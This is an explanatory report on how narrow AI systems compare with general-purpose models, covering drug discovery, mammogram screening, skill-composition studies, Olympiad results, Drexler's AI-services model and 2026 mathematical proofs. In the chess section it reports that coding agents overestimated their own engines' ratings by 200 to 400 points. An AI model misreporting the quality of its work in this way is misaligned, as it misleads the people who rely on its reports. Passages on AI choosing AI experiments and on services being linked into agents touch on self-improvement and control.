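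Reducing failures would help much more than increasing speed. Raising the pass rate in phase 2 from 33 to 50 percent would produce about one and a half times as many drugs from the same number of candidates. But many drugs fail because blocking the chosen protein doesn't help patients enough, and knowing the protein's structure more accurately can't prevent those failures.

Bilodeau reports that few drugs found or designed with AI have reached trials, and that those that have tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, though the advantage might not last in later phases. A good computer model can help chemists avoid molecules with obvious safety problems, but it takes trials in patients to show whether a drug works. One AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS, from Verge Genomics, did not get past an early trial.

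By October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. The FDA expects to decide in early 2027. It is debatable whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and Nimbus's head of research doesn't call it one.

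Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better example, because AI proposed both the target protein and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The next trial began in September 2026. Researchers plan to treat about 320 patients for a year, which faster computers can't shorten, and the main results are due in October 2029.

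Isomorphic Labs, the company most closely connected with AlphaFold, is further behind. Founded in 2021, it reported encouraging results in November, but only from preclinical research (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that the company had raised $7.7 billion but was still preparing its first drugs for human trials.

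### Mammograms and radiologists

AI that reads medical images can affect patients sooner, because hospitals already have the scans and the doctors who act on them. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 percent, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

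This is an improvement in both quality and cost, but even here the room for improvement was limited. A perfect reader would have found 36 percent more cancers than the pairs of radiologists did, and the radiologists with AI found 9 percent more. Finding a cancer also helps only if treatment works better when it starts earlier. One sign of this would be fewer cancers appearing between screenings. These were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

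Demand for radiologists has not fallen, though some people expected it to. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. She also cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues and supervising scans.

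If AI cut all image reading by 44 percent, as in the Swedish trial, it would save such a radiologist 16 percent of the working day, which the speed-up formula converts to an overall speed-up of 1.19. Hospitals that order a fifth more scans would then need as many radiologists as before. The calculation is rough, because mammograms are more uniform than most scans and the study of working time is from 2012. It also assumes that a radiologist keeps reading alongside the AI. The saving would be larger if hospitals let AI read some scans alone.

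### Cheap arithmetic inside programmable machines

Arithmetic is the best example of a narrow ability that had large effects. In 1900, doing all of a company's sums for free would have saved it little more than some clerks' wages. But once arithmetic was part of a programmable computer, programmers could turn other work, such as bookings, engineering design, typesetting and telephone switching, into arithmetic. This raised arithmetic's share of the work, which is p in the speed-up formula. When a task's share rises from 5 to 50 percent, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 1.05 times to 2 times.

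Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the United States since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. They also estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines improving just as fast. According to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk on the same research, automation accounts for around half of all economic growth. The exact figures are uncertain because ChatGPT supplied part of the data. The general result fits a model with bottlenecks, in which automating new tasks raises productivity a lot, while making the same few tasks ever cheaper raises it little.

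AlphaFold lacks this advantage. Programmers found ways to turn bookkeeping into arithmetic, but nobody can turn it into a problem about protein structures.

The model may also explain why the benefits of automation arrive late. A business switches a task from people to machines when the machines become slightly cheaper, so it gains almost nothing at first. The gain grows over the following years as the machines improve. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up strongly in the mid-1990s, about 50 years after ENIAC.

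AlphaFold may also need more time. The fastest precedent Hill and Stein describe is saquinavir, a drug that blocks a protein the AIDS virus needs to multiply. Biologists first reported the protein's structure in 1989, and the FDA approved the drug in 1995, after speeding up its procedures because of the epidemic. A drug that followed the same schedule from AlphaFold's 2021 release would arrive in 2027. Hill and Stein's data stop in 2024, so the lack of a visible effect on drug research is weak evidence about the long run.

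Wider use of AlphaFold could increase its effect, though perhaps not among structural biologists. Sun and colleagues found that adoption in that group rose quickly, slowed and then levelled off, as it has for many earlier tools. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that the number of papers AlphaFold influences across all fields was still growing.

Some benefits never appear in the statistics. DeepMind gives away AlphaFold's predictions, so economic output doesn't rise when a biologist downloads one instead of spending a year on an experiment. Hill and Stein's data on drug tests come from a public database of mostly published results, but companies do much of this testing and keep the results to themselves. Patent data also leave out whatever companies keep as trade secrets. Any of these gaps could hide a large effect. New medicines would be harder to overlook, because companies must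 apply for approval before selling them.

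## One system with several superhuman skills against a collection of narrow systems

A computer with a calculator, Stockfish, KataGo and AlphaFold installed is superhuman at four tasks, but the programs share little besides a processor. Installing KataGo doesn't make Stockfish better at chess, and someone would have to write software to connect two of the programs before they could work on a problem that needs both. The number of tasks at which a machine is superhuman therefore can't show whether it is one capable system or a collection of narrow ones.

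### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Example | What the skills share | Who or what picks the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm, trained separately for each task | AlphaZero | The training method | The person who loads the network |
| One set of weights, trained on many tasks | Gato | The weights | The network, from its input |
| One model that calls narrow tools | A chatbot with a calculator or chess engine | The model that calls them | The model |
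| A coordinated collection of services | Drexler's model of AI services | Ways of passing work along | People, software or another service |

AlphaZero is one algorithm that trains a separate network for each game, and the network that plays chess can't play Go. Still, people often describe it as one system. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that it taught itself to master any two-player game without hidden information. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists its successor MuZero as general-purpose AI, alongside GPT-4. Both descriptions fit the algorithm better than the trained players. Sharing an algorithm isn't enough to make the players one system, because nearly all neural networks learn by much the same procedure. By that standard, nearly all of them would be parts of a single system.

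In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a network with a single set of weights trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Depending on its input, the network outputs a word, a button press or a movement of the robot's joints. It learned most of its game and robot skills by imitating recordings of other programs, many of which had trained on a single task.

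A model that calls tools can have far fewer abilities of its own. It can pass Turing's ten-digit multiplication to a calculator and return the exact product, even if it would have made mistakes by itself. Hassabis expects the next generation of general models to call AlphaFold in the same way when they need a protein's structure. Such a model would be only as accurate as AlphaFold on the questions it passes on.

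Many real products mix these arrangements. Four tests help show how unified such a system is: whether its skills improve one another, whether it can combine them on new problems, whether it picks the right skill without help, and whether its skills fail together.

### Transfer between tasks

To test for transfer, a researcher can train one copy of a system on tasks A and B and another on B alone, with the same data for B. If the first copy does better at B, training on A helped. The three AlphaZero players could not show transfer between games because they were trained separately.

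Gato could have benefited from learning many tasks in one network, but mostly didn't. Critics pointed out that DeepMind found little or no transfer between very different tasks, and that Gato sometimes controlled robots better when DeepMind left text and images out of its training. They compared it to a folder of separate programs with a script that opens the right one. They also proposed a harder test, arguing that a general network is worth building only if it does better on a new task than the closest existing single-task program does after further training.

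Gato's defenders replied that the original programs aren't always available. Some of the examples came from people, and others can come from searches too slow to repeat or from programs that work only in a simulator. Copying all of these into one network is useful even without transfer. They also expected larger networks trained on more tasks to show more transfer, but Gato was too small to test this.

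### Combining skills on new problems

Ten separate skills give a user ten functions. If a system can combine any three of them, it also has

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

triples to draw on. With 20 skills there are 1,140 triples, so doubling the number of skills multiplies the triples by more than nine. The count exaggerates the benefit, because many triples are useless. Nobody needs a program that combines checkers, poker and protein folding. But a biologist may well need one that can read papers, predict a structure and design an experiment.

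*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) measured how well language models combine skills. It used a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor or a particular form of logical argument, and a list of 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. Each test drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to illustrate all the skills in a passage on that topic, using at most k − 1 sentences. One test called for a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical argument and some everyday physics in a passage about duelling. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who claimed that victory was as certain as the fall of a dropped object and who would blame any defeat on uneven ground. It used one sentence too many, but corrected this when asked to check.

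The table shows the share of combinations for which the best of three attempts earned full marks. The strict version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit when the text names a skill.

| Skills to combine | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | Not tested | 4% | 36% | 12% |
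| 6 | Not tested | Not tested | 29% | 8% |

At a success rate of 68 percent, a system with ten skills could use about 82 of the 120 possible combinations of three. Much of GPT-4's decline may come from failures on single skills rather than difficulty in combining them. It illustrated about 88 percent of the requested skills when asked for three and 84 percent when asked for six. If the failures were independent, it would include all three skills 68 percent of the time and all six 35 percent. The actual figures were 70 and 29 percent.

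GPT-4 graded these answers, including its own. Yu and colleagues checked samples and found GPT-4 more reliable than the other grader they tried, though they noticed that models tend to give higher grades to answers from their own model family. Human graders were not clearly better, since they disagreed considerably with one another.

A model could also score well by recalling passages from its training text. Yu and colleagues used a large public text collection to estimate how often this could happen. An uncommon skill appeared in at most 1.44 percent of sentences and a topic in at most 0.22 percent, and the collection had at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with five particular skills and one particular topic is

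0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7 percent of the combinations should have appeared in the collection, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent, so at least five in every 12 of its successes must have been new combinations. With six skills, the expected number falls to 0.001, so almost all the successes should be new.

The argument is clever but rests on little data. About 39 of 100 random sets of five skills would contain no common skill, so the 12 percent figure rests on roughly five successes. Yu and colleagues tested only pairs of skills for independence, and the public collection may differ from GPT-4's training text. The result for six skills is more convincing because the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 80 to explain it away.

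Later experiments controlled the training, so researchers knew which combinations were new. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) trained small LLaMA-2 models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models became better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills left out of the training, which is also a form of transfer.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to study two skills, recalling facts stored in the weights and reasoning from new information in the prompt. Models trained directly on problems that needed both skills were right 90 percent of the time on familiar facts and lines of reasoning, but 18 percent of the time on new ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, closed this gap only in models that had already mastered each skill separately. The order of training determined whether the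 model learned to combine the skills or just memorised the examples.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) adds an artificial word to a small language model's vocabulary for each new skill. In the experiment, the model learned two kinds of logical argument from 300 examples each, none containing both. It could then use both in one text with high accuracy.

Together these results make it hard to describe a language model as a list of separate functions. But they involve short texts and small synthetic problems, and none of the skills was superhuman. Skills are also easier to combine in language, because one sentence can contain both a metaphor and an argument, whereas a chess move and a protein structure have no such common form.

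### Choosing the skill to use

The prompts in Skill-Mix list the skills to use, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have chosen them itself. Gato does choose, but this is fairly easy because an Atari screen looks nothing like a view from a robot's camera. Choosing is harder when two skills apply to similar inputs or when it isn't clear from the problem which skill is needed.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether openly available models could combine basic skills shown as examples in the prompt. Adding examples of the simple tasks sometimes made performance worse, because the models struggled to recognise which skill belonged where. Examples with written-out reasoning didn't solve the problem. Performance improved when the researchers matched each example to the corresponding step of the task, so at least part of the difficulty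 was in choosing the right skill for each step rather than in performing it.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) studies problems about data structures, the ways programs organise information. It distinguishes three obstacles: longer chains of steps, switches from one skill to another, and steps that depend on much earlier results. A model can have every skill a problem requires and still fail when it has to switch between them.

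A model with tools faces a similar difficulty, because it has to know when a tool would do better than it would. For example, a calculator doesn't help if the model confidently multiplies without it. With a collection of services, people can choose which service to use, which is reliable but slow, or they can leave the choice to a program that needs some understanding of every service.

### Shared failures

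Separate programs usually fail independently. The ring trick that defeats KataGo has no effect on Stockfish. But if one set of weights produces many skills, damage to those weights should affect several skills at once.

Yu and colleagues found that Tigerbot-70B, which ranked above LLaMA-2-70B on a popular leaderboard, earned full marks on only 6 percent of pairs of skills, compared with 28 percent for LLaMA-2-70B. They suspect that developers of several such models trained them on material resembling the leaderboard's tests, which harmed the models' general writing ability. The developers keep most of their training data secret, so this is unconfirmed.

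Systems with separate weights can also fail in the same way. The ring trick worked against several leading Go programs, probably because they had learned by similar methods. This matters when one system checks another's work. If each misses 5 percent of errors independently, only 0.25 percent get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 5 percent still get through.

Tools bring a different kind of shared failure. If AlphaFold predicts the wrong protein structure, every later step that relies on it may be wrong too. If the model that calls the tools misinterprets the user's question, it may send them all the wrong request.

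### Specialists and generalists at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind entered a small set of specialised systems, and a year later DeepMind and OpenAI used general-purpose models.

AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning, worked on the other five. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five, including the hardest problem in the contest. With AlphaGeometry 2's solution, the two systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal according to McKay's *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad*.

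| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Medal standard | Silver | Gold | Gold |
| Language of the problems | Formal, after translation by people | English | English |
| Time | Up to several days | Contest limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Special preparation | Systems built for mathematics | Extra training on proofs, past solutions and general hints | None for the Olympiad, according to OpenAI |

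Experts had to translate the 2024 Olympiad problems into a formal language, which lets a computer check each step of a proof. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a model that worked from the original wording. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* lists what DeepMind gave the model, including good solutions to earlier problems and tips on how to approach the contest. OpenAI's model had no internet access or tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former Olympiad winners graded its proofs.

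The seven extra points are worth only one problem, and the exams were from different years, so they are weak evidence that generalists are better. The change in what people had to do is more informative. In 2025 one model read the question, identified the type of problem, chose a method and wrote the proof. It reasonably met the tests of combination and choice, at least within mathematics.

It is less clear what the result shows about transfer. If OpenAI's model had no training for the Olympiad, it must have applied skills learned elsewhere. But The Decoder notes that OpenAI disclosed little about the model's training data, design or costs. Gemini was also a general model, but it had extra training on proofs.

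Generality wasn't sufficient either. *MathArena* (2025) tested publicly available models on the 2025 problems, and the best scored slightly under 40 percent, or fewer than 17 points. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry had done much better on the previous year's exam. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved one problem of medium difficulty and come close on two others. It regards the gold medals as a fuller development of abilities that public models already partly had.

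The specialised systems were partly a stage in developing the general models that won. Hassabis writes that AlphaProof helped lay the foundation for DeepMind's general models, and that AlphaGo inspired Deep Think's approach to the 2025 contest.

Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored 42 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. It was the smallest model in its family. Huawei also reported a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). An investor who gave the questions to four more systems, including one from the mathematics startup Axiom Math, reported 42 points for each. With so many systems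 getting full marks, the exam can no longer show whether specialists or generalists are ahead.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

A collection of narrow systems might cover so many tasks that it no longer matters whether it is one system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that superintelligence could arise this way. Drexler's basic unit is a service, which the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as a system that completes a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. Translating a document is a service, but running a company indefinitely in pursuit of some goal is not.

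Drexler argues that because developing AI also consists of tasks, such as designing and testing networks, automating those tasks lets developers produce new services faster, including better services for developing AI. If no existing service can do a task, the collection can help build one that can. In his account, the collection eventually covers nearly everything people want done, at a superhuman level. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that the improvement takes place across many tools and the people who use them instead of inside one machine.

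Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities. In the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that in his model "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The model allows for agents, but as products for particular purposes, not as the source of progress. He also thinks a service can have very broad knowledge and still do only one job. For example, a translation system might have more knowledge of the world than any person and use it only to translate.

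A collection of narrow systems could meet most definitions of superintelligence, since those definitions refer to performance across domains. The strictest definition compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of coordinated experts, and it would be odd to let the humans pool their abilities but not the machines. *Keep the Future Human* makes a similar comparison for human-level systems, likening full general AI to many top experts combined. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, suggest asking which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence, rather than which model is smartest.

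### Coordination and missing links

Coordination is one difficulty for Drexler's model. Ten services can form 45 pairs and 100 can form 4,950, and each pair may need its own way of exchanging results. Errors also build up from step to step. This happens in a single system too, so it is a disadvantage of a collection only to the extent that passing work between services adds errors.

Language models have made it easier for services to exchange results. If every service can read and write ordinary text, developers don't need a separate connection for each pair. Text is a poor format for some results, though, such as the coordinates of several thousand atoms. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a follow-up, extends the services model to language models and presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

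Hassabis raises the more serious objection that specialised models, however impressive, aren't enough for the largest scientific problems, which need general systems that can find connections between subjects. A service for chemistry and a service for medicine may each work perfectly without either detecting that a result in one field answers a question in the other. Nobody would order a service to find that connection, because nobody would know to look for it.

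But his own example partly supports Drexler. DeepMind's AI co-scientist, a group of several agents that debate hypotheses, arrived at an explanation of antibiotic resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. A collection can therefore find connections, at least when its members are broad enough to handle one another's subjects.

The main weakness in using Drexler's model to connect narrow systems with superintelligence is that the narrow systems in this history could not build their successors. People at DeepMind saw that methods from Go might help with proteins, and they adapted them. Drexler's collection needs a service that can do this for almost any task, and such a service would have to be very broad. Drexler replies that development can draw on many specialised tools, and that a superhuman range of abilities doesn't require a single superhuman agent.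 This is a good argument against assuming that superintelligence must have goals of its own, but a weaker one for the claim that breadth can come from narrow parts alone, because something still has to decide which part to build next.

Drexler accepts that services could help people with bad intentions and make it easier to build dangerous agents. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks services might be easier to control but is likewise concerned about misuse. Someone could also connect the services into an agent, even if each was designed for a limited task.

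## Whether general-purpose models differ in kind from the narrow record

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That month a public ranking put the newest Claude model at about the level of a club player in chess. This unevenness resembles that of narrow systems, which excelled at one task and were ordinary or useless at others. But no chess program ever helped prove a theorem, so the resemblance may be superficial.

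### Uneven abilities

A jagged profile is a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities in one system. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures such profiles by testing ten abilities that psychologists study in people. A system can earn up to 10 points for each ability, and a total of 100 corresponds to a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
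|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each score is capped at 10, so exceptional mathematics can't make up for a missing memory, as it could in an ordinary average. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but the unevenness seems to be common to the whole field. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated 18 capabilities for six AI systems and found more variation between capabilities than between model families. The cause is therefore more likely to be something the developers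 share, such as their training methods, than the choices of one company.

Jagged doesn't mean narrow. KataGo would score close to zero on all ten of these abilities, while GPT-5 scored zero on one.

### Chess without an engine

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several language models each play 32 games against chess engines of different strengths, then estimated the models' ratings on the scale of the website Lichess. They also built their own model, Queen, by connecting a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela. The rating for that network comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

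| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, choosing moves without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Early version of Queen without Leela's network | 514 |

According to the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score between four and five points in 100 games against the median grandmaster, and about one point against Leela's network. In ordinary positions, 11 percent of its moves reduced its expected win rate by a tenth or more, which is about four serious mistakes in a 40-move game. The last figure in the table is a rough upper limit, because the version it describes lost every game.

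Newer models are not much better. In mid-November the rating site chessbenchllm put Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867, which it converts to roughly 2130, 1760 and 1650 on the FIDE scale. These estimates are uncertain. Gemini's rests on 13 games and has a 95 percent range of more than 400 points, and the site rates GPT-5.6 Sol almost 500 points lower than Bhaskar and colleagues do. Even so, no general-purpose model is close to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. Claude Fable 5.2 tries an illegal move about once in 55 attempts, so it would try at least one in about half of all 40-move games.

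The models' chess skill has also followed their general progress only loosely. On the same site, a version of GPT-3.5 from September 2023 is rated 1643, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out almost three years later. At the "high" reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 is rated 378, while its predecessor, GPT-5.4, is rated 1148. If the reasoning that helps models with mathematics carried over strongly to chess, such reversals should be rare.

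Chess also complicates a popular explanation of the jagged profile, that models improve most where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check the result of a chess game perfectly, and developers could generate as many training games as they wanted, but they have probably put much more effort into programming and mathematics because customers value those more. Automatic checking makes rapid progress possible, but developers still have to decide to train for the task, as DeepMind did for Go.

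A general-purpose model can get around its weakness at chess by writing a chess program. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested engines that coding agents had written from scratch. The best was rated 2096, and most of the agents overestimated their engines' ratings by 200 to 400 points. A person directing a coding agent can get a much stronger engine. In the forum post *Sable 1.6*, Hogarth describes an engine that Claude coded under his direction in about a week, with an estimated rating of 3200 on the engine scale. He designed the approach and ran the training and tests himself. An engine of that strength would very probably beat any person. Coding agents can also build a self-play learner like AlphaZero for Connect Four within three hours on consumer hardware.

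Whether dedicated engines are still ahead therefore depends on whether they are compared with a model alone or with a model and its tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. By that standard, a language model supplied with Stockfish is superhuman at chess. Stockfish still provides the chess skill, but the ability to judge when to use it, or to write a similar engine, is the model's own.

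### The open problems of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Apart from a simple set of known exceptions, Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the usual estimate.

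Several AI results led up to the proof. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In September, an internal OpenAI model solved another Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. In October, an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have already worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

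The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, proved in early November, concerns how much of its input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question. The theorem means that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer the question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have understood the proof.

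None of these results came from a system as narrow as Deep Blue. What people contributed varied considerably.

| Result | System | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Better bound on the zeta zeros, August | Unreleased Claude | Asked it to prove the whole Riemann hypothesis |
| Several hundred results, October | OpenAI model | Gave a single prompt for most of them |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November | Research system running an Anthropic model | Built the system, which found the proof on the third day of a run |
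| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude | Guided it for months |

Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was therefore not the work of a machine alone, but Claude's role also differed from that of the calculators earlier mathematicians used, which did not suggest ideas.

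### Why a proof checker matters

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how other people confirmed the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

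The checker plays much the same part here as the rules of Go did in training AlphaGo Zero. It tells a system whether it has succeeded, however difficult the problem. This also makes very long projects possible. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians already had a proof on paper, so the task was to fill in every detail, which took 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Suppose a system gets each intermediate theorem right 99.9 percent of the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting all 29,500 right would be

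0.999^29,500 ≈ 0.00000000000015,

or about one in 6.6 trillion. With a checker, it can detect each failure and try again. The 11-day run is therefore good evidence that Claude can organise a long project, but weaker evidence that it would stay on course where mistakes go unnoticed.

In older tests, AI agents did much better against human experts on short projects than on long ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high. The agents in that comparison are now well out of date, and the Fermat project shows how far the limit on project length has moved in mathematics.

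### Real freelance projects

Very little paid work can be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects for which evaluators judge its result at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at a high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

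The score rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, or roughly one doubling every three months. It can't double twice more without passing 100 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent, so the best result comes from one model and isn't typical of the field.

This is stronger evidence than the mathematics that general-purpose models differ in kind, because the projects vary and the work is judged by a reasonable client's opinion rather than a formal check. A freelancer's brief is also much less precise than the rules of chess, though the clients had still decided what they wanted. The index shows one system approaching professional quality on many kinds of project, which none of the narrow systems did. It doesn't show that the model is superhuman at freelance work, because the professional's work was better on almost three projects in five.

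Genewein and colleagues list other large projects from 2026. AI ported Bun, a 500,000-line software tool, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and drafted patches for them. Both are software tasks, where tests can catch many mistakes, so they support the view that checking matters and also that one model can do varied work.

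### Choosing experiments

General-purpose models can also work on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran every participant's experiments. This separated research judgement from programming skill.

For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43 percent as much experimental compute to get equally far. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best human attempts only three or four months before Opus 5.5.

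The standard is demanding because it uses the best human attempt on each task, not the average. But the study used only eight tasks, which the researchers chose. It doesn't show whether the model would have picked worthwhile questions, a decision that can matter more than the choice of experiments. The efficiency gain also applies only to the experiments, so a whole research programme would speed up by less.

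AlphaGo Zero improved itself too, since each network generated better training games for the next. But it could only become better at Go, and it couldn't change the training procedure DeepMind had written. A model that chooses good AI experiments can help people find a better training procedure, for itself or for other systems. This is the beginning of the process Good described in 1965, though people still decide which models to build and pay for the computers.

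### White-collar employment

If general-purpose models were already replacing people across many tasks, employment data might show it. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) summarises a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

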